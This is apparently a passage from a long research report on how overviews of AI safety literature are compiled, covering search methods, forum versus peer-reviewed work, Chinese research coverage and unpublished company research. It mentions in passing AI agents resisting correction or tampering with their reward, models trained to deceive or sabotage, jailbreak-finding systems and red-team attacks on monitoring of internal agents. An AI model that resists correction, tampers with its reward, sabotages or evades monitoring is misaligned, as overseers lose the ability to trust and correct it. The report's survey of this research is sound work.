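Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh were responding to the view that AI safety is mainly about existential risk. They worried that this view drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public, and turns people who doubt the predictions of catastrophe against safety measures in general. To find out what the research covers, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that index journals and conference proceedings in many disciplines. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to match three groups of terms:

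1. a term for AI, such as "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning";
2. a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
3. a term connected with designing, deploying, operating or decommissioning a system, such as "model", "data", "online" or "delete".

The third group can hardly have excluded any papers, because nearly every machine learning abstract mentions a model or data. Most of the filtering came from the second group. But "robust" is so common in machine learning that the search as printed would probably match far more than the 2,666 papers the team reports, so there may have been another limit that the methods section doesn't mention.

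The 11 starting points for the citation search included the 2016 agenda by Amodei and colleagues, a proposal to have AI systems debate each other, and a survey of unlearning. This was also the team's way of catching influential preprints. After screening, the team sorted the remaining 383 papers by the risks they address:

| Risk, from most papers to fewest | Typical problem |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier makes mistakes because its data is corrupted or mislabelled |
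| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system needs to do |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from people's preferences |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent does damage while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters a model's inputs or poisons its training data |
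| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or tampers with its own reward |

The few papers that discuss existential risk directly are in the last group. Most papers on agents with the wrong goals are in the fourth-largest group, lack of control enforcement, so alignment is not the smallest topic.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field and a natural continuation of older work on keeping aircraft, medicines and other technologies safe. They add that they don't mean to play down existential risk.

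### How much of the conclusion comes from the search

A search for the word "robust" was bound to find a lot of robustness research. Suppose a database holds 300 papers whose abstracts contain "robust" and 100 others whose abstracts contain "safe" or "align". If someone searches for all three words, robustness papers make up three-quarters of the results. If they leave out "robust", those papers drop out of the results, although the research in the database is the same.

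The requirement that a paper state a need for safe AI should have corrected for some of this, but the team may have applied it loosely. One of the papers it picked as representative is about retraining models quickly. When the team used software to group the terms in titles and abstracts, one of the four groups was mostly about classification, including standard methods such as random forests. That group's main themes were noise, accuracy and performance on new data.

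The review supports the conclusion that AI safety isn't only work on existential risk, since hundreds of papers deal with failures of present systems and give safety as a reason. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also dispute that the field is "primarily" about existential risk. Testing that claim about proportions would take a sample that doesn't favour either side, and theirs leaves out the sites where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Readers also can't tell from a paper's topic why somebody wrote it. Hendrycks, for example, made different pitches to academics and forum readers.

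Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge most of these limits. They say that following citations only partly makes up for relying on peer-reviewed work, and that a complete analysis would cover LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They expect the bias from adding their own keywords to matter little because there were so many papers. Random mistakes do tend to cancel out in a large collection, but more papers wouldn't correct the bias if the two reviewers consistently read them in one way.

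The review also describes the field at an earlier stage. Its search ended on 1 November 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of safety papers at the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied more than quadrupled.

### Why theoretical alignment work appears on forums

According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, agent foundations had its own website, the Agent Foundations Forum, from about 2015 until the Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018. The new site's founders said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they thought it would allow faster and more comprehensive review.

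Agent foundations also fits badly into machine learning conferences. One problem in the field is whether an AI system that can rewrite its own program would keep its original goals. This problem has no dataset or benchmark, and a researcher may spend months trying to state it precisely. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) say in *An Alignment Journal coming soon* that some foundational work needs closer checking than a blog post gets, but has little chance at a conference because it doesn't improve results on a widely accepted benchmark.

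Silva and Oduro classified 37 of the 2,182 conference safety papers they counted (1.7%) as agent foundations. Arb Research's 2025 review, which covers forums, lists ten outputs under agent foundations and 55 under other theoretical headings, such as corrigibility, which together make up about 8% of its roughly 800 links. The categories don't match, so the difference only suggests that counting mainly peer-reviewed papers misses theoretical work. Agent foundations alone has about as small a share of Arb Research's list as of the conference papers, so the larger loss may be in neighbouring theory that has no established name outside the forums.

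### What peer review adds and what it costs

The Alignment Journal, a new publication that grew out of MacKinlay and Riedel's proposal, has compared the existing venues. By its account, forums are extremely fast, and a few popular pieces attract close scrutiny, but most work there never gets a careful reading from an expert. Academic institutions also give little credit for commenting on a post. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Workshops sometimes accept good alignment research but filter it poorly, and a workshop paper does little for a researcher's career. The people who made the comparison have a new journal to promote, though they criticise forums as well as their academic competitors.

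People disagree about how much reviewers help. An earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, argued that research confined to preprints or the Alignment Forum rarely gets deep feedback. A commenter who had published several physics papers replied that the only useful thing a reviewer had ever told them was that an equation contained a typo. The other comments, they said, were about whether the papers should be accepted.

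This is one person's experience, but even reviewers who only filter papers can save an overview's compilers a lot of reading. Compilers who rely on that filter also adopt its standards. If a conference rejects papers without benchmark results, an overview of its papers will leave them out too, even if the compilers would have liked them.

Peer reviewers can also affect how authors describe their work. A 2021 paper on imitation learning proposed a way for an AI system to copy a human teacher while keeping the probability of a catastrophe low. The accompanying Alignment Forum post described the work as being about mesa-optimisers, which are systems that develop goals of their own during training, but the paper never used the term. Someone reviewing that year's research suggested that peer reviewers might have been the reason, and complained that the omission made the paper's importance much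 harder to see. It would also hide the paper from anyone searching for the term.

An overview that counts mainly peer-reviewed papers can also miss recent work, because publication can take years. "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper on decision theory by Levinstein and Soares, was available by 2017 but didn't appear in a journal until 2020. A 2019 review of peer-reviewed work would have missed it, although people in the field had been able to read it for two years.

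An overview limited to papers can miss criticism as well as new ideas. One of the better objections to Ren and colleagues' capability correlations came in a comment on a forum post, and Christiano made his concession about the timing of RLHF in a comment thread.

A typical forum post is still less reliable than a typical paper. Many posts are short, tentative or wrong, and readers can upvote a post because they like its conclusion. An overview that includes forum posts therefore needs some other way to choose among them, and earlier overviews tried several.

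### Overviews that include forum posts

Between 2016 and 2021, a pseudonymous reviewer wrote an annual survey of AI safety research for people deciding where to donate. The 2021 edition compared each organisation's output with its budget. It covered policy and forecasting as well as technical work, and discussed forum posts alongside papers.

The reviewer often argued with what they read, much as a journal's reviewer does, but where everyone could read it. For example, Critch wrote a post about how competition between companies could end in human extinction even if each company's AI was aligned. The reviewer objected that strong competition normally benefits consumers and that companies gain nothing by antagonising a rich and powerful humanity.

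The method covered small groups better than large ones. The Center for Human-Compatible AI published so much that the reviewer discussed only the pieces that seemed most interesting, but would have covered the entire output of an organisation with a single report. The series had stopped by 2023, the year Arb Research began its own with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, which described itself as not primarily meant to direct donations.

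Riedel and Deibel also had donors in mind when they released their TAI Safety Bibliographic Database in December 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The database did not require peer review. It included any work that a preprint server would accept, as long as the work had substantial safety content, was written for researchers, and was directly motivated by concern about transformative AI. It left out papers that would probably have been written without that concern.

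This rule is nearly the opposite of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's. Riedel and Deibel exclude most research on the safety of self-driving cars and include most work on decision theory for very capable AI. They say most papers on adversarial examples were written for other reasons. The two reviews also seem to treat Hendrycks's work differently. A paper he led is one of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 11 starting points, but in the comments on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel called some of his papers "very borderline" and expected to drop them later. Riedel thought these papers would have been written even if nobody worried about transformative AI.

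Judging motive has the weakness already described for the Safety Conception. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute began studying the risk of catastrophe long before most AI researchers took it seriously, and a reader suspected that its papers would be included more easily than similar work from elsewhere. Riedel agreed that this could happen, because the institute's papers would explain how they related to transformative AI. Riedel also admitted that such an explanation might persuade a non-expert of a connection that didn't exist.

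The same database shows how a source boundary can reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical safety papers in 2020 than in 2019, but the total went up if they included blog posts and other web content:

| Technical safety work counted | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from organisations focused on safety | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
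| Papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +29% |

"Papers" here includes preprints and institutional reports, so a strictly peer-reviewed count would be smaller. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain the fall, but suggested the pandemic, delays in finding recent papers, and a move towards blogging as possible causes. They warned against relying on the rise. A blog post usually contains less research than a paper, and they had collected posts haphazardly. The database included only posts notable within the community, which favours well-known writers. Other people later built a search site, *AI Safety Papers*, on the database, so some of its users may never have seen the inclusion rules.

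A dataset from 2022 took in far more. Its compilers wanted to capture the state of alignment research, and collected 6,062 items:

| Type of item | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 | 35% |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 | 22% |
| Full-length papers and manuscripts | 1,079 | 18% |
| Wiki entries | 582 | 10% |
| Transcripts of lectures and interviews | 494 | 8% |
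| Newsletter summaries | 420 | 7% |
| Books | 23 | less than 1% |

By this count, someone who read only papers would miss more than four-fifths of the items but much less of the substance, since newsletter summaries and many interviews repeat what is in the papers, and a wiki entry may be a few paragraphs long.

The dataset's compilers also collected 28,259 LessWrong posts, but used them only for comparison, along with papers from neighbouring and unrelated fields. A LessWrong post therefore didn't count as alignment research unless it was also on the Alignment Forum, even if it resembled posts there. This rule is convenient when there are too many posts to read, but it lets whoever controls posting on the Alignment Forum decide which ones count.

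Overviews that include forum posts also miss some research. Arb Research's 2025 review processed every Alignment Forum post from the year it covered, but its compilers say it still mostly missed work that is hard to write up. They didn't cover private documents and chat groups, the only places where some early research exists. Because they worked quickly, they would also have found it easier to recognise a post with a clear method and result than one whose author was still working out the question. Peer reviewers also favour work with a clear method and result, so a forum-based overview would miss some of the same research as an overview of peer-reviewed papers.

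### Newer routes to review

Riedel, who once catalogued this literature, is now among those trying to get more of it reviewed. In October 2026, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open for submissions. The journal pays its reviewers, and a reviewer writes a public summary of each accepted paper's strengths, its weaknesses and who should read it.

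One proposed pay scale for reviewers starts at $100 plus $20 a page. An excellent review earns double, each week left before the four-week deadline adds $100, and writing the summary adds $300. Someone who wrote an excellent review of a 20-page paper in two weeks, and then the summary, would get 2 × $500 + $200 + $300 = $1,500. The organisers consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable because they estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. They had already tried paid reviews and summaries at a 2025 conference, at about $850 a paper. The summaries could be especially useful to people who compile overviews, such as those at Arb Research.

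The Alignment Journal invites work on agent foundations, decision theory and moral philosophy. A submission's main claim must still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors will therefore reject papers that only introduce a benchmark, and most tests of what a model can do, unless they include a theoretical advance. They welcome proofs that something is impossible, and failed attempts to formalise an idea if the author can explain the failure. For now, they are unlikely to review work on ethics or governance.

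One of the first manuscripts on the Alignment Journal's website shows how a forum idea can become a paper. People on LessWrong have long feared that human values are fragile, meaning that a powerful AI pursuing a slightly wrong version of them would cause a disaster. The manuscript models an AI system that passes an idealised form of alignment training and then optimises the world. From this model, the manuscript works out how accurate the training must be to keep a system with catastrophic values from passing. Reviewers can check that argument line by line, which would be hard with the original worry.

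The most speculative work will probably remain on the forums. When MacKinlay and Riedel first announced their plans for a journal, a commenter asked whether it would take philosophy that wasn't yet clear even to its author, arguing that the most important questions about alignment are at that stage. One of the organisers replied that a new journal could damage its reputation by publishing in areas with less objective standards, but that a journal would be pointless if it excluded the work that matters. They later published a scope that accepts conceptual arguments that are "precise enough to be wrong", which would rule out much of what the commenter had in mind.

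With few exceptions, authors must also put their work on a standard preprint server before submitting it, so most people with only a forum post would have to rewrite it first. The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research without publishing it, might offer a more direct route. In its *Team Discussion* (2026), members consider whether to evaluate a post by the philosopher Toby Ord about how well reinforcement learning scales, and whether to take on more technical safety research.

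These projects won't immediately change what a search like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's finds, because Web of Science and Scopus assess a journal before they index it. In the meantime, compilers could list forum posts and record whether an expert has reviewed each one. They should also link a post to any paper that grew out of it, so nobody counts the same work twice.

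## How well do Western overviews cover Chinese and other non-English research?

Source boundaries also affect which countries an overview covers. Chinese AI safety research can go missing for three separate reasons:

- **Language filters.** The compilers exclude anything without an English title or abstract.
- **Gaps in databases.** The compilers search a collection that doesn't include the relevant Chinese journals.
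- **Unfamiliar authors.** The work is in English and easy to find, but the compilers don't follow the people who wrote it.

Machine translation would fix the first problem but not the second, because it doesn't give anyone access to the journals. Neither translation nor a bigger database would fix the third, but asking researchers in Beijing or Shanghai to comment on a draft might.

### What is missing from ETO's database

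The first two problems affect ETO's counts. ETO can still count a paper in a Chinese journal if it has an English title or abstract, but many Chinese journals aren't in the database. ETO covered them better before it and many other organisations outside China lost access, which ETO blames on Chinese policies.

Comparing Chinese with Japanese gives some idea of how much Chinese research is missing from ETO's database. ETO describes Chinese as the most common language in academic publishing after English, but among the more than 280 million articles in its database, Japanese is the second most common title language, at 5%. ETO could find more Japanese safety research by translating titles it already holds, although it says that translating everything would cost too much, whereas for much of the Chinese research it would first have to get the journals back.

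### The country figures

ETO's latest figures cover English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. "Top-cited" articles are the most-cited tenth of each year's safety articles.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles | Top-cited as a share of the country's articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 916 | 14% |
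| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 313 | 13% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 100 | 4% |

Chinese articles are about as likely as American ones to be highly cited, so compilers can't justify leaving them out by saying that nobody uses them. Some highly cited articles count towards both countries' totals, because ETO counts an article with authors in Texas and Beijing once for each country. Still, Tsinghua University has more top-cited safety articles than any other organisation in ETO's table, with 145 compared with Carnegie Mellon's 126.

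Indian researchers, by contrast, publish largely in English, so language filters should hardly affect them. They have almost as many articles as British researchers, but few of theirs are highly cited. ETO compares each article with others from the same year, so recency alone doesn't explain this. A search that follows citations, like part of Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's, would therefore tend to miss Indian work. Citation counts can't show whether that work is weaker or whether researchers elsewhere overlook it.

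### Why the American share fell by half

The United States had a much bigger lead in earlier releases. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, which covered 2017 to 2022, the American share was 40%. It was 30% in ETO's next release and is now 21%, while the Chinese share has stayed at 12%. Some numbers below are approximate because they are calculated from ETO's rounded figures.

| Years covered | All safety articles | American articles | Chinese articles | American share of top-cited | Chinese share of top-cited |
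|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 12,000 | 3,600 | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 13,500 | 5,400 | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | 11,829 | 6,772 | 30% | 16% |

A new definition of safety doesn't seem to be the reason, since none appears in ETO's log of major changes. The denominator also seems to be defined the same way throughout, as all the safety articles ETO found, including those with no record of where their authors work.

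Part of the fall is real, because research grew faster in other countries. But that can't explain why the number of American articles fell by about 1,700 between the last two releases. The period covered moved from 2018–2023 to 2019–2024, and American output rose by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the American total should have risen.

The underlying data must therefore have changed. In October 2025 ETO updated its data sources and the software that matches authors to organisations. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. Some articles that ETO once credited to American organisations may now be credited to another country or to none.

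Many articles probably have no country recorded. The ten leading countries together account for at most 56% of the total. For the rest to come from other countries, at least 27 more would each have to publish about as much as Japan, which is tenth with 931 articles. If a quarter of all articles had no country recorded, the United States would account for 28% of the remainder and China for 16%.

The drop in the American share from 40% to 21% therefore doesn't measure American decline. The ratio of American to Chinese articles is a better guide, because articles with no country affect it less. ETO's figures imply 3.3 American articles for every Chinese one in the first release and 1.7 in the latest. The gap in any recent year is probably smaller. If output in both countries grew at a steady rate, the latest totals imply about 2,500 American and 2,100 Chinese articles in 2024.

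### Arb Research's paragraph on China

Arb Research's 2025 review discusses China in a short paragraph in its section on companies. It says that Chinese companies often don't try to be safe, even by adding ordinary safeguards, and that they release a model's weights, which let anyone run it, as soon as they finish training it. It also mentions informal reasons to doubt the companies' capabilities. Its only comment on Chinese academic research is that it is growing. The China entry lists no outputs, compared with 21 for Anthropic, 14 for Google DeepMind, 13 for OpenAI and six for Meta.

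The criticism of the companies has some support. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had those results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately. Counting releases can exaggerate the problem, because a company that publishes results for its main model but not for 19 small variants would score only 5%.

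Chinese companies also publish safety research that isn't tied to a particular model. ETO credits Tencent with 162 safety articles for 2019 to 2024 and Alibaba with 125, one more than Meta. ETO's broad definition probably accounts for many of these. But ETO applies the same definition to Meta, and Arb Research found six outputs for Meta and none for the Chinese companies.

The paragraph has also dated quickly. In September 2026 Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported a staged release of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, and in October it reported that ByteDance had a new safety department. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* called DeepSeek's absence from a 2025 round of Chinese safety commitments conspicuous, but DeepSeek later paid for an outside evaluation. According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), Concordia designed and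 ran the tests, DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. These developments don't show that Arb Research was wrong in 2025, but someone using its review as a guide to China today would be misled.

Chinese academics may still appear elsewhere in the review, because the rest of it is sorted by topic, not country. However, the team relied heavily on authors it already knew, a few English search phrases, English-language forums, and Twitter, which the Chinese government blocks. It could therefore have missed a paper on jailbreaks from Shanghai even if the paper was written in English.

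### Overviews by Chinese groups

For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that researches and advises on AI safety, built a public database of papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors. The database includes only papers on large general-purpose models or on AI for scientific research. It covers robustness, deepfake detection and the misuse of AI in chemistry as well as alignment, so its range of topics is wider than Arb Research's in some respects. It is far narrower than ETO's because it excludes safety research on smaller models.

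Concordia's counts have risen quickly:

| Period | Papers per month |
|---|---|
| Seven months to late 2023 | 6 |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

The last two figures are from Concordia's 2026 report, as told in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

The findings of Concordia's overview, like those of Western overviews, depend on its inclusion rules. The 2024 edition found little Chinese research on interpretability, but explains that much of this work uses models too small for its database. The list of key research groups shrank from 13 in the 2023 edition to 11 in the 2024 edition, even though the number of papers had more than doubled, because a group now needed a senior author with at least three recent papers. By 2026 the list had 28 groups.

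It isn't always clear which research to count as Chinese, either. The 2024 list includes a team at ByteDance, a Chinese company whose safety researchers worked in the United States, and Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in English in 2023, was led from Peking University. Ji and colleagues want AI systems to be robust, interpretable, controllable and ethical. They divide the field into training systems to be aligned, and checking and governing the systems that result. They therefore count governance as part of alignment, whereas Arb Research leaves it out as a separate subject. This difference doesn't show that Chinese researchers prefer a wider boundary than Western ones, because Concordia, which is Chinese, draws a narrower boundary than ETO, which is Western.

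### One Chinese term for safety and security

Dropping the language filter and searching Chinese journals for a translation of "AI safety" would turn up a lot of work that few English-language overviews count. Concordia AI explains that the usual Chinese term also covers AI security, which means protecting AI systems from attack. Concordia leaves out most security topics, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, but keeps misuse and resistance to hostile inputs. In 2024 it found that safety and security projects at several Chinese industry associations were mainly about content and data security.

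Content security is the hardest part to classify. The same training that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb can stop it from discussing the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that key parts of the Chinese state's view of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. Under the Safety Conception, a censor could say that training a chatbot to avoid such political topics aims to prevent harm, but most Western compilers would disagree. Compilers could reasonably list the training method and leave out its political application, as long as they disclosed the omission.

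### Looking for particular Chinese work

Several Chinese projects from the period that Arb Research reviewed show how the different causes operate.

Alibaba published a report in 2025 on how it aligns its models, attacks them to find weaknesses, and screens their content, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. Arb Research's entry on Chinese companies doesn't list the report, and the company survey by Delaney and colleagues covers only Western developers.

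Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested AI coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Arb Research would exclude this work whatever country it came from, because it concerns misuse. The Chinese think tank also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance, because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term. An overview that concentrates on loss of control will include less work from institutions with these priorities.

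CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, wrote a 2025 report on governing AI safety and security. Ding presented its main points to English readers in *ChinAI #343*. Most overviews would leave out the original, both because it is in Chinese and because it is about governance.

In 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published a framework for managing severe risks, along with tests of leading models. Arb Research's rule excludes the framework as policy, but its list has headings for several kinds of dangerous-capability tests, so the lab's tests could fit under those.

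Western lists sometimes include Chinese work. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, included a paper on unlearning by the ByteDance team in its selection of the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. International documents such as the Singapore Consensus also rely less on contacts in any one country.

### Is there simply less Chinese safety research?

Western compilers might reply that they list little Chinese work because there is little to list, and ETO's early data supports them. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, 25% of all AI articles from 2017 to 2022 had Chinese authors and 18% had American authors. Among safety articles, 12% had Chinese authors and 40% had American authors. Relative to its total AI research, the United States was therefore producing more than four times as much safety research as China. The language filter applies to both sets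 of figures, so it could explain the difference only if Chinese researchers were more likely to write in Chinese about safety than about other AI topics.

The reply is weaker now. The Chinese total has grown much faster, and in ETO's latest data the United States accounts for 21% of both safety research and research on AI in medicine. China accounts for 12% of the safety articles and only slightly more, 15%, of the medical ones. The two countries have almost equal shares of research on autonomy, which includes self-driving vehicles and systems of several cooperating AIs.

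Chinese safety research may also look scarcer than it is because much of it happens at universities. Twenty of the 28 groups on Concordia's 2026 list are based at one. Nick Corvino, a writer quoted by EconoTimes, says independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", and foreign charities must register or work through a Chinese partner to fund them. A professor in Beijing whose students spend half their time on jailbreaks would probably not appear in a head count based on the staff of safety organisations.

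Low output can explain why a country has few entries, but not why an overview misses a larger share of its work. Suppose Chinese groups write 100 relevant papers and everyone else writes 1,000. An overview that lists 30 of the Chinese papers and 300 of the others covers 30% of each. If it lists only five of the Chinese papers, the lower share must have some cause other than low output.

Anyone could test this by taking the papers in Concordia's database that meet Arb Research's stated rule and comparing the share the review included with the share for similar papers from elsewhere. There should be enough papers to compare, because Chinese groups were writing about 430 a year at the rate Concordia recorded for June 2025, and Arb Research's whole list has about 800 links. Many of the 430 would fail the rule because they deal with misuse or with attacks on present systems. China AI Bulletin,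 a newsletter that follows Chinese technical safety papers, was founded on the view that people discussing international coordination often have an incomplete or outdated picture of Chinese work. The comparison would show how much overviews of the field contribute to that.

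## How do overviews deal with research that companies do not publish?

Language filters and narrow searches exclude some published work, but AI companies also do some safety research that they never publish. Staff use a new method to test or monitor the company's own models, and people outside hear about it months later or not at all. Anyone who surveys these companies has to decide how to interpret gaps in their published work.

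### Eighty papers from three companies

The fullest attempt is the 2024 survey by Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They wanted to help governments and charities avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway. They included relevant papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were on the website of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, or whose first author worked at one of them. They searched the three websites by hand and used software to search a large preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in their titles.

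They took their 11 categories from existing research agendas and from experts they consulted, and put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

| Category | What the research tries to do | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's preferences, even where people struggle to judge the output | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turn a model's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 | 24% |
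| Robustness | Improve a model's worst performance on unusual inputs | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Find out whether AI systems seek power, and prevent it | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | Make models report their beliefs and reasoning accurately | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | Build systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs | 2 | 3% |
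| Unlearning | Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Create simple examples of deception or other bad behaviour to study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | Reduce risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a model can do even if it has the wrong goals | 0 | 0% |

The first version had only 61 papers because the faulty code mentioned earlier had hidden nearly a quarter of the final total. The team published its code and its list of papers so others could look for further omissions.

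### The missing interpretability papers

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on *IAPS* (2024), Stein-Perlman's LessWrong post sharing the survey. He estimated that the list missed about half of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work from the period. He also thought the team had mislabelled two papers, but he was looking at a language model's provisional labels, which the team had since corrected.

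Conmy named seven items missing from the survey. Three were interpretability papers, and two were blog posts that he considered as good as Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", which the survey had counted. The other two were papers that qualified as interpretability only under a loose definition. He thought a loose definition was fair because the survey's human feedback category included almost any paper about aligning a model after its initial training.

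Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had no search term in the title and no link from the company's website. He accepted that this was a limitation but didn't want to add papers for one company and not the others. As for the blog posts, the team had counted the Circuits Updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, and preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

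That rule is consistent, but it means the survey partly measured how companies label their web pages. In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". Google DeepMind's researchers posted comparable work on the Alignment Forum and got no credit for it.

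The omissions affect comparisons between companies more than comparisons between topics. Including all seven items would have raised interpretability's share of the survey from 24% to 30%, still behind human feedback. But the survey attributes 12 interpretability papers to Anthropic, which leaves at most seven for the other two companies together, so Conmy's additions would at least double their total. Later work that reuses the survey's data, such as Strauss and colleagues' review, can have the same gaps.

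Another commenter, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, took the small number of papers as strong evidence that most safety research happens outside the leading companies. Ryan Greenblatt replied that counting papers was a poor way to judge this, although he thought outside researchers had probably contributed more to safety overall. Stein-Perlman also called counting crude, because it doesn't account for the quality of the papers and can leave out valuable work that isn't a paper.

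### Why companies withhold research

Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research. Some of this research also makes models more capable, so publishing it could help competitors or foreign governments. Publishing details of a safeguard could help people get around it. Sometimes nobody wants to take the time to write a paper.

Anthropic's work on jailbreaks shows how little a company may publish when security is a concern. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of developing an internal method for finding jailbreaks that get past the filters that stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. In October, Anthropic reported that it had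 built an automated system and met the goal early. This is substantial robustness research, but a full description might teach attackers how to beat the filters. A survey of papers would miss the October update.

When researchers don't write a paper for lack of time, their work may still be public, but in a form that surveys don't count. In the October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The introduction says that the team shares some minor results because it is unlikely to write a paper about them. The details of this result are in a LessWrong post, and the researchers also released their code and an interactive demonstration. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers also used a forum post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Conmy, Smith and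 five others, December 2025), to explain why they had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

These reasons apply more to some topics than others, so published papers aren't a representative sample of companies' research. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research fairly harmless to publish, but expect companies to withhold an unusually large share of their robustness research. So although the survey has nearly twice as many papers on interpretability as on robustness, the companies may not have done nearly twice as much work on it.

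### Guessing from incentives

To account for unpublished research, Delaney and colleagues considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation with customers and recruits, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. If a topic has few papers but companies have strong incentives to study it, they may have done a lot of unpublished work or may soon do more. If the incentives are also weak, the topic probably needs outside funding.

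Human feedback does well on all three counts, since it makes embarrassing or illegal answers less likely and the product more useful. Research on power-seeking does badly, first because most of the danger lies in the future, so the company gets little credit for the research now. Regulators also can't simply ban seeking power, because much of it is legal and acceptable. Finally, a model that avoids acquiring resources or pursuing a goal persistently may be worse at jobs such as managing a supply chain.

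The team concluded that three topics had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design.

This is a sensible way to make a first guess, but it may miss the most important factor behind interpretability research, the second-largest category. The team thought that better interpretability would bring companies only indirect economic benefits and that most customers wouldn't notice it. It suggested that Anthropic might publish so much on the subject because of its own values and history. Yet the team deliberately left companies' values out of its analysis, since it is hard to predict which topics they would favour and commercial pressure might erode them.

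It can also be unclear whether an incentive encourages or discourages research. A company might avoid interpretability for fear that progress would encourage governments to demand explanations of its models' decisions, or invest in it to be able to meet such demands before its competitors. According to the survey, companies might also avoid model organisms because examples of deceptive AI could lead to new rules. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post, sanyer, pointed out that this depends on what a company expects to find. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and couldn't, regulators might worry less.

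The same commenter asked why the list of neglected topics didn't include the control of untrusted AIs, which had no papers either. Leaving it off now looks right, because Anthropic and OpenAI had evidently both put control methods into use by 2026. According to the *Updates* page of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, outside researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents in early 2026, and another three weeks attacking OpenAI's later that year.

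The forecast for model organisms has held up less well. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published a test of whether its audits could catch models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, which is the kind of work the survey's forecast covered. But this is only one company, and the incentives had already failed to explain its research.

### Counting titles

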